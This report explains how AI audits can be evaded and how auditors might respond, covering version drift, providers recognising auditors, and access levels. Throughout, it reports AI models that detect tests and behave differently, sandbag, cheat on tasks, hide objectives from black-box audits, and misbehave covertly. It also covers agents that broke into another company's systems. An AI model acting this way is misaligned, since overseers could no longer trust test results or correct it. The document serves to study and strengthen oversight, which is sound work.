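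Outsiders can compare a reseller's Claude with Anthropic's, but they have no trusted, independent reference for Anthropic's own version. At best, they can compare it with its own earlier answers, which Gao and colleagues suggest as another use of their test. The agency could save the chatbot's answers from its March test and repeat some of the questions every month. This would detect large changes since March, but not a difference that already existed then. A pass also covers only the period of the test, and a provider that recognises an audit can send those requests to the genuine model.

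Version pinning removes some of the doubt. The customer requests an exact version of a model, usually by a dated name, and the provider keeps serving that version until retiring it. However, Panin cites a warning from Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues that providers retire models on short schedules and change the software around a model while its pinned name stays the same. Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have prevented the routing error, and pinning Opus 4.6 would not have stopped Anthropic from lowering Claude Code's default effort. A pin would be useful to the agency only if it covered the reseller's instructions, filters and settings as well as the weights. A customer who stays on an old version also keeps its faults.

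A signed change log would help auditors work out why a result had changed. The provider would record and date every change to the model, instructions and settings, and digitally sign each entry so that later alterations could be detected. If the chatbot's failure rate doubled in April, the agency could see what had changed just before. A signature proves who wrote an entry, but the provider could still leave changes out of the log. A log also wouldn't have listed Anthropic's routing error before Anthropic knew about it. Buyers can also use their contracts to require that providers notify them of changes.

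Stronger checks need the provider's cooperation. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of whether answers follow the right distribution from checks that use a shared seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Someone with the weights and the seed can rerun a particular request and compare the answers directly. Small differences will remain because hardware and software vary. Even with randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between commercial services and their own copies of two models across 100 queries.

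Hardware attestation comes closest to proving that users get the system that was tested. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or weights, and signs it with a key from the chip's maker. A user can compare this code with a published one. For a closed model, an auditor could record the code during the test, and users could later check that theirs matches. Nobody outside the company would need to see the weights.

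The slowdown from this protection looks manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or by just under 3%. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. The slowdown may be different for larger models that run across many chips.

Getting providers to adopt attestation is the harder problem. Someone has to publish trustworthy codes for the weights and for the software that serves them, and outsiders need to be able to inspect that software. Users also have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. Attestation would have to cover every request, or a provider could attest one server and send most customers to another. It also proves only which program ran, so attestation would still succeed if that program had a bug like the one that put Thai characters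 into English answers.

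## Can a system pass an audit and behave differently in use?

Yes. Updates, routing errors and model swaps can make a system behave differently in use, and these mostly happen whether or not anyone is testing. The audit itself can also cause a difference. A company that recognises an auditor can give that auditor better answers than its customers get, and a model that detects a test can change its behaviour without the company intending it. These two problems need different remedies, because keeping the questions secret stops a company from preparing for them but may not stop the model from identifying them as test questions.

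### When the company recognises the auditor

In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

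An AI provider could cheat an audit more easily than Volkswagen cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen had to put its software in the cars it sold, where investigators could eventually examine it. An AI company runs the model on its own computers, so it could treat an auditor's account differently without giving customers any software to inspect.

Meta came close to this in Japan, though with advertisements rather than a model's answers. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of adverts as a "simple test" of how well it tackled scams. Staff identified the search terms that people most often used to find fraudulent adverts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta then ran those searches repeatedly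 and deleted the scams they turned up. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the removals were genuine enforcement, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Meta did remove real scams, but afterwards the regulators' searches were a poor guide to how common scams were elsewhere on its sites.

A dishonest company may need to change very few answers. Suppose a city tests a system that approves or rejects applications for housing aid, using 200 applications from men and 200 from women. The rules allow approval rates to differ by 5 percentage points, and the true gap is 6. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by changing two answers out of 400. Godinot and colleagues show that the company has to change at least

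(d − ε) × n

answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap and n is the number of cases in the smaller group. Tests that include few members of a minority are therefore the easiest to fool. Even if the auditor already knew the system's true answers to 50 of the 400 applications, the chance that these included one of the two changed answers would be less than one in four.

### Can cleverer questions or private knowledge help?

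Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that choosing questions more carefully often can't help an auditor limit how unfair a model could become after the audit. They assume that the company answers the auditor honestly and has to repeat those answers if anyone asks again, but can change everything else about its model once the audit is over.

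If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, its decision about one applicant reveals nothing about how it will treat another. No choice of questions then protects the auditor better than a random sample with the same number of people from each group, and even that sample gives little protection. Checking 10% of all possible applicants in each group fixes only those decisions. The company could still choose a gap in approval rates between the groups from a range 180 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200.

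A random sample still accurately measures the system as it was during the audit, but it can't prevent the company from changing the system later. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and gaps between two groups, so it doesn't strictly apply to a chatbot. But most black-box auditors don't know what kind of model the company uses, which puts them in the same position as an auditor facing a completely flexible model. In experiments on three datasets, more flexible models also left more room for manipulation, although the effect was smaller on one dataset.

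Auditors can more easily catch a company that changes its answers only for the audit if they privately know some of the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. When the company alters answers to look fair, some of them become wrong, and an unusually high error rate can expose it. But if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible.

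In simulated audits using census records and photographs of celebrities, private cases caught only part of the manipulation. Depending on the set-up, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the audits grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap it could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups, where the model judged whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Unaltered answers are rarely wrong on that task, so altered ones stand out. Predicting whether someone has a job is harder, so altered answers can pass for ordinary mistakes.

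### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that recognises a test might behave better or worse than it does in use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that a model could sandbag a test of dangerous capabilities on a person's instructions or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

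Business Standard reports that Anthropic also found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations.

Counting how often a model mentions a test can badly understate how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. The institute's more recent tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening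 (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An outsider who sees only a model's final answers, and not its reasoning, has even less evidence.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, and compared the results with similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

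The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a model that suspects a trick has a reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

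These results come from six models and one test, and the test cases only approximately match real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so it could help to rank models even though it understated how often they respect warnings.

An outside experiment found that a model cheated less when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when an added opening line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also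 hinted at what the test was measuring, so the result fits OpenAI's finding that the test's supposed purpose matters most.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals linked to recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some forms of suppression made misbehaviour more common, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

Evaluation awareness can make a score too high or too low, so auditors can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. It is most concerning when they test AI agents in invented emergencies. It is a smaller problem for a city's chatbot, because a question about rental deposits looks much the same whether it comes from a tenant or an auditor.

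### Hidden objectives

A model could also conceal an objective from everyone who questions it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues introduced a blind exercise to test whether auditors would notice. Some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and others tried to discover them with different levels of access. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions, while methods that look inside the model could recover the objective. In their own experiments, Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed a narrow hidden loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when the auditor did.

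This kind of loyalty is much harder to find than the everyday flattery that the agent in *AuditBench* detected reliably. It appears only in rare circumstances, and if the test never includes them, more questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Secret questions and unannounced tests

The simplest way to stop a company from preparing for a test is to keep the questions secret, but the company has to receive a question before its system can answer it. Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a partial solution. The company first answers a large set of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a secret sample of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. A company that wants to be confident of passing has to alter answers across the whole set.

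The auditor also plants check questions, to which it already knows the system's true answers, for example because it asked them through the public service. An altered answer to one of these exposes the company. The calculations behind the proposal assume that a company tries to hide half of its unfairness and that the auditor has 50 check questions:

| What the system predicts | Groups compared | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, secret sample |
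|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method did worst on hate speech, where the true gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. It also needs a law or contract that requires the company to take part, and it assumes that the large set resembles real use.

Auditors who can't use such a method have to replace their questions regularly, because a company can store every question it receives. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether the system has changed. Repeating some old questions solves that problem, but the company has had time to prepare for them.

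An auditor can also test without warning through an ordinary account, as the New York reporters did with the city's chatbot. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators usually have to announce their audits, which gives a company time to prepare. A regulator could ask the same questions in an announced audit and through ordinary accounts. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the company may be treating the auditor differently, though different account settings could also cause the gap.

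A company may notice an auditor's ordinary customer account if it sends thousands of unusual questions. Ordinary customers also can't switch off a product's safeguards, so these accounts don't suit the biological and chemical tests that Anthropic ran on a version without them.

### Inputs and records from real use

Keeping test questions secret and using ordinary accounts does not stop a model from recognising a test by its content. A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. The models classed these conversations as tests about as often as they did real traffic, and far less often than they did traditional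 evaluations.

After release, the researchers compared their forecasts with records of real use. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model worked about as well overall as the method did. The worst forecast was for the use of web search as a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2.

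Outsiders can't get OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five OpenAI models to forecast how often the models fail in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, or 4.0 if the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, which is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures in agents' work, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats.

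A company could also prepare for WildChat, because it is public. The emails and calls a city agency has received are safer test material, because the company can't see them until the agency sends them. Even real tasks may not be enough to disguise a test of an agent. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated replies from an agent's tools can reveal that the setting is artificial.

Records from after launch avoid this problem, because they show what the system did when nobody was testing it. Suppose the agency found 14 failures in 1,000 questions in March, then reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers from its June logs and finds 30. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. To find the cause, the agency could first ask the March questions again through an ordinary account. If the failure rate is still about 1.4%, residents are probably asking harder questions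 than those in the test. If it has risen, the agency can repeat the questions through the account it used in March. If the rate is high only on the ordinary account, that would suggest the system treats the March account differently. If it is high on both, that would suggest the system has changed.

Logs reveal a failure only after someone has encountered it, and a very rare failure may take months to appear. OpenAI adds that automated monitors miss some misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. If the reseller keeps the chatbot's logs, the agency has to trust the company it is checking to hand over all of them.

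## What does an auditor gain from deeper access?

An auditor with deeper access can read a model's internal activity, train it further or see what the company's own tests found, none of which is possible just by asking the model questions. How much this improves an audit depends on what the auditor is looking for. A city agency can count its chatbot's wrong answers without seeing inside the model, but an auditor looking for behaviour that someone has hidden may find nothing by asking questions.

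### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Much of the debate goes back to a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They point out that queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can prove that none exists. A random sample can still put a limit on the failure rate if future queries resemble the sampled ones. Their argument is much stronger for backdoors, in which a hidden trigger switches on bad behaviour, because a random sample will almost never include the trigger.

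Good answers can also come from bad reasoning. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have biases in how it reaches decisions. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't help much, since language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

Access to the weights makes the search for failures more efficient because it lets an auditor calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. For an image of 1,000 pixels, one calculation gives all 1,000 effects, while a black-box tester who changes one pixel at a time needs about 1,000 queries. The advantage is smaller for language models, because words can't change by small amounts, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on these models are competitive. They also note that several of the most effective attacks on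 GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a white-box method that researchers ran on an open model. The resulting prompts also worked on the closed models, so outsiders can get part of the benefit without the developer's permission.

Looking inside a model might also, in principle, provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match. But this test would rarely reassure the auditor, because a chatbot that can repeat what the user said about politics must hold that information somewhere, whether or not it panders.

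Fine-tuning, or further training, can expose abilities that earlier training has hidden. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. An auditor who fine-tunes a model this way learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what customers could do if the company lets them fine-tune the model.

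An auditor who reads a company's documents can learn what it has already tested and concentrate on what it missed. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The city agency would probably find the reseller's instructions and test results more useful than the model's weights, which its staff couldn't interpret.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that white-box access and thorough documentation are necessary for rigour, though not sufficient. They argue convincingly that more access gives auditors more methods, but they don't measure how much this improves audits. "Necessary" is also too strong for questions about outputs alone, since the *Gender Shades* audit measured error rates rigorously with black-box access.

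### How much access, how many queries, how much computing?

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the benefit of deeper access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by simulating auditors with different combinations of model access, queries and computing. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, that learned one audit task from labelled examples. More computing meant a larger probe. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's numerical score or word probabilities, and the deepest added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

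For two of the three tasks, they report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a lie detector, this is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2. If each lie is paired with each honest reply, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

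| Task | Systems audited | More queries | More computing | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results | 1,650 small classifiers (programs that answer yes or no) | Cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, with larger probes | Cut it by 2 to 10 points | Cut it by 1 to 3 points |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped | Raised the average AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
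| Detect lies | Four language models | Added 0.17 to the AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 | Added 0.13 with the first visible hidden layer, and 0.01 or less with each further one |

Deeper access matters little for measuring a fairness gap because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers are enough to calculate it. The benefit of computing may partly come from the experiment's design, since the probe had to learn how to estimate a gap, whereas a human auditor could subtract one average from the other.

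In the manipulation task, the auditor asks about one case and the developer returns the model's answer to a similar case that gets the opposite decision. The auditor can't tell from a yes or no which case produced it, so the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made. Access to hidden layers helped because they carry traces of the substituted case. This assumes that the developer hands over genuine internal data from that case. A more determined developer might fake the data too, although Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer. An auditor who could run the model independently wouldn't need a detector, and one who privately knew some of the true answers could catch part of the cheating with black-box access.

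The lie detectors were trained on transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had been instructed either to answer honestly or to deceive. Their average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The value of access varied a lot between models. From the reply text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule based on one model could require too much or too little access to another.

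These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More transcripts often made detection of new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

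The fall is more serious in practice than it looks. Suppose that scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 then catches about 83% of lies, and one with 0.67 catches about 4%. If only one reply in 1,000 were a lie, even the better detector would raise about 999 false alarms while catching about 83 lies in a batch of 100,000 replies.

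The experiments are also a long way from a real audit. The classifiers took only five numbers as input. The language models were real, with up to 72 billion parameters, but they mostly lied because they were told to. The charts that compare combinations of resources show only the best of 64 runs for each combination, so they overstate how well the simulated auditors typically did. The simulated auditors also couldn't fine-tune the models or change their activations, so the experiments don't test some of the strongest white-box methods. The results are evidence that the value of access depends on the task, but they aren't a good guide to how many queries a particular audit needs.

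### Can more queries replace access?

More queries can sometimes substitute for deeper access. Suppose a model's chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. An auditor who sees the probability the model gives to each option can estimate the average score as precisely with 1,000 questions as a black-box auditor, who sees only the answers, can with 3,000. Sending 2,000 extra questions is cheap, so a company that wants to keep the probabilities secret could reasonably allow more queries instead.

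*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that different kinds of access generally can't replace one another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find with black-box access even if the auditor has the full training data. The manipulation experiment supports this claim, since no number of queries made up for seeing only the final answers.

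Some tests require an auditor to alter the model's processing as well as observe it. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through its tasks, which nobody can do through an ordinary account. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

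Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning, its activations and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune it. If the developer can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do so too. As a general rule, it proposes that outsiders get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the proposal is sensible because the developer has already built the tools, and any gap between its own tests and the outsiders' is easy to describe.

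### Two scales for describing an audit

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question several versions, including one trained without safeguards, read the raw reasoning, and turn filters on and off | Hidden instructions, a list of safeguards and how well they work, topics excluded from training | At least 20 business days |
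| AL2 | See word probabilities, fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Read and change activations, examine the filters separately | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They match these levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They interpret AL1 as the minimum, which is still more than many evaluators have received. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. As far as the researchers knew when the paper came out in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

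In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels, which describe how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions about a company.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026 |
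| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Early 2027 at best |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen | Late 2027 at best |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depend on investment that may not have happened. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they audited is the one customers get. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a fraud like Volkswagen's might go undetected at both levels.

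Access levels such as AL3 describe what an evaluator receives. A month of full access to one model would meet AL3's requirements on access and time, but the evaluator would learn little from it about the company's other models or its security. AAL-3 is an assurance level, which describes what the evidence can support. It also requires white-box access, along with years of monitoring, the authority to examine any part of the company, and payment from someone other than the company.

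The scales also define "black-box" differently. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores behind word probabilities, but Charnock and colleagues class access to logits as grey-box or white-box. They count access to raw reasoning text as black-box, although ordinary customers often can't see it. A contract that requires "level 1 access" could therefore be disputed, and a list of permissions would be safer.

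### What companies fear

Companies that refuse deeper access usually cite trade secrets, theft of the weights and the demands on their staff. These are legitimate concerns. Even access to word probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to, and a record of how to get round a company's safeguards would be useful to criminals.

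*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, rates different kinds of access against risks such as theft, tampering and leaked passwords. The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Every kind of access carried some risk, even asking questions and seeing test results, which carried the least. Permission to change a model's internals carried the most, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Google supported the project, and the ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, but the ranking is plausible.

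The cited example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending copies of weights to evaluators, but a much weaker one against letting them work on the company's own computers, since the weights would stay there.

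The risk of giving auditors deeper access also has to be compared with the risks the company already accepts. Ordinary customers can try to copy a model by collecting its answers, as OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. Employees see more than most auditors would, and Casper and colleagues point out that employees may also be more likely to take secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

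The objection about staff time is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies use standard terms and assign one employee to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do. That would save some negotiation, but they concede that the security measures themselves take time and skills that a company may lack.

### Access without a copy of the weights

The simplest arrangement is a connection that lets an auditor run approved analyses on the model without downloading it. Casper and colleagues describe a variation in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and then submit those tests to run on the real one. They warn that even without access to the weights, an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of internal data. Someone would have to settle disputes about which requests are safe.

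Auditors can get more freedom by working on the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors from about 80 countries do at nuclear sites. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, records of each session, security checks on staff and computers that don't allow exports. Other industries already use these measures, and they could work now. But a visit guarantees only the access that the company agrees to. Goyal and colleagues note that investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face couldn't query the main model involved. The company may also be able to see an auditor's secret questions if the auditor works on its computers.

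Hardware enclaves, the sealed areas of a processor that can prove which model is running, can also protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that enclaves protect data even while the processor is working on it, which ordinary encryption does not. For an audit, the developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the questions. The chip confirms to both which program is running, and that program releases only what they have agreed on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an arrangement in which each side learns nothing but the final result, so the developer can't prepare for the questions or store them for next time.

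*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live use of an enclave to run a private test on a closed commercial model. The non-profit AVERI and the industry consortium MLCommons ran private safety questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small models that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

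Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. It adds that chip makers have achieved this partly by giving up protection against physical attacks. That matters if the auditor distrusts whoever owns the computer. In the test with MLCommons, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the auditors had to trust that Google hadn't tampered with the hardware.

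An enclave that releases only a score also prevents the auditor from reading the worst answers or following up on something odd. In the sabotage audit of Claude, a person identified all the saboteurs by reading the worst transcripts. The two sides could agree to release some transcripts, but each transcript would reveal a little more about the model.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, a company shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the company to one set of weights. It then proves that those weights produced a particular answer or score. *NanoZK* (2026) splits this proof into one piece for each layer of the model and links the pieces, so nobody can swap a layer unnoticed. Producing a proof takes minutes, which is acceptable for an audit or spot checks but too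 slow for live chat.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use a similar method to prove how well a trained model scores on text that an auditor chooses. For the operations they covered, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, proving the answers to 10,000 questions one after another would take about 15 days. Many computers could share the work, but the leading commercial models are probably much larger. The auditor also has to decide what to measure before the company can prove it, so the method suits a fixed test better than a search for hidden behaviour.

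## Who audits, with whose permission and whose money?

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only the company behind it can provide unreleased models, internal records or staff to interview. Unless a law obliges the company to cooperate, it can refuse or set conditions. Outsiders currently work under four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Usual access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
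|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited researchers | An ordinary account, or the weights if the developer publishes them | Universities, donors, newspapers | The researchers, though the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue |
| Hired or invited evaluators | Models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The company, or donors | The evaluator, often after the company has removed confidential details |
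| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, records and staff, for weeks or longer | The company, or donors | Depends on the contract |
| Government institutes | Early access by voluntary agreement, or published weights | Taxpayers | The government, except for what a company shares in confidence |

Invited evaluators have become freer to publish. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR asked people not to call those tests audits. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), and published its conclusions.

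Readers can't easily see the limits on this freedom. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on good relationships with the companies, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and refrained from making some unflattering claims. It also offered companies a "silent exit" from the project.

Evaluators also have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames AI companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms.

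Embedded evaluators can examine things that customers cannot see. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents and found new weaknesses both times. CNBC (2026) reports that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards at Anthropic and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

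### Government institutes

Government institutes don't depend on company money, but they answer to politicians. In September 2025 the US institute, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. DeepSeek had released the weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers without permission, and DeepSeek could not treat it differently from other users. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

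CAISI had excellent access and could publish what it liked, but its independence is more doubtful. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for it to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof of American dominance. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would advocate for both US interests and rigorous measurement in international discussions. Politics clearly influenced which questions CAISI asked, but that doesn't make its figures wrong, and other researchers can run similar tests on the published weights.

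Most of the leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute wants to test before release are American. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities considered them secure. The British government announced on 12 October that the institute would be able to test new models before release after all, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

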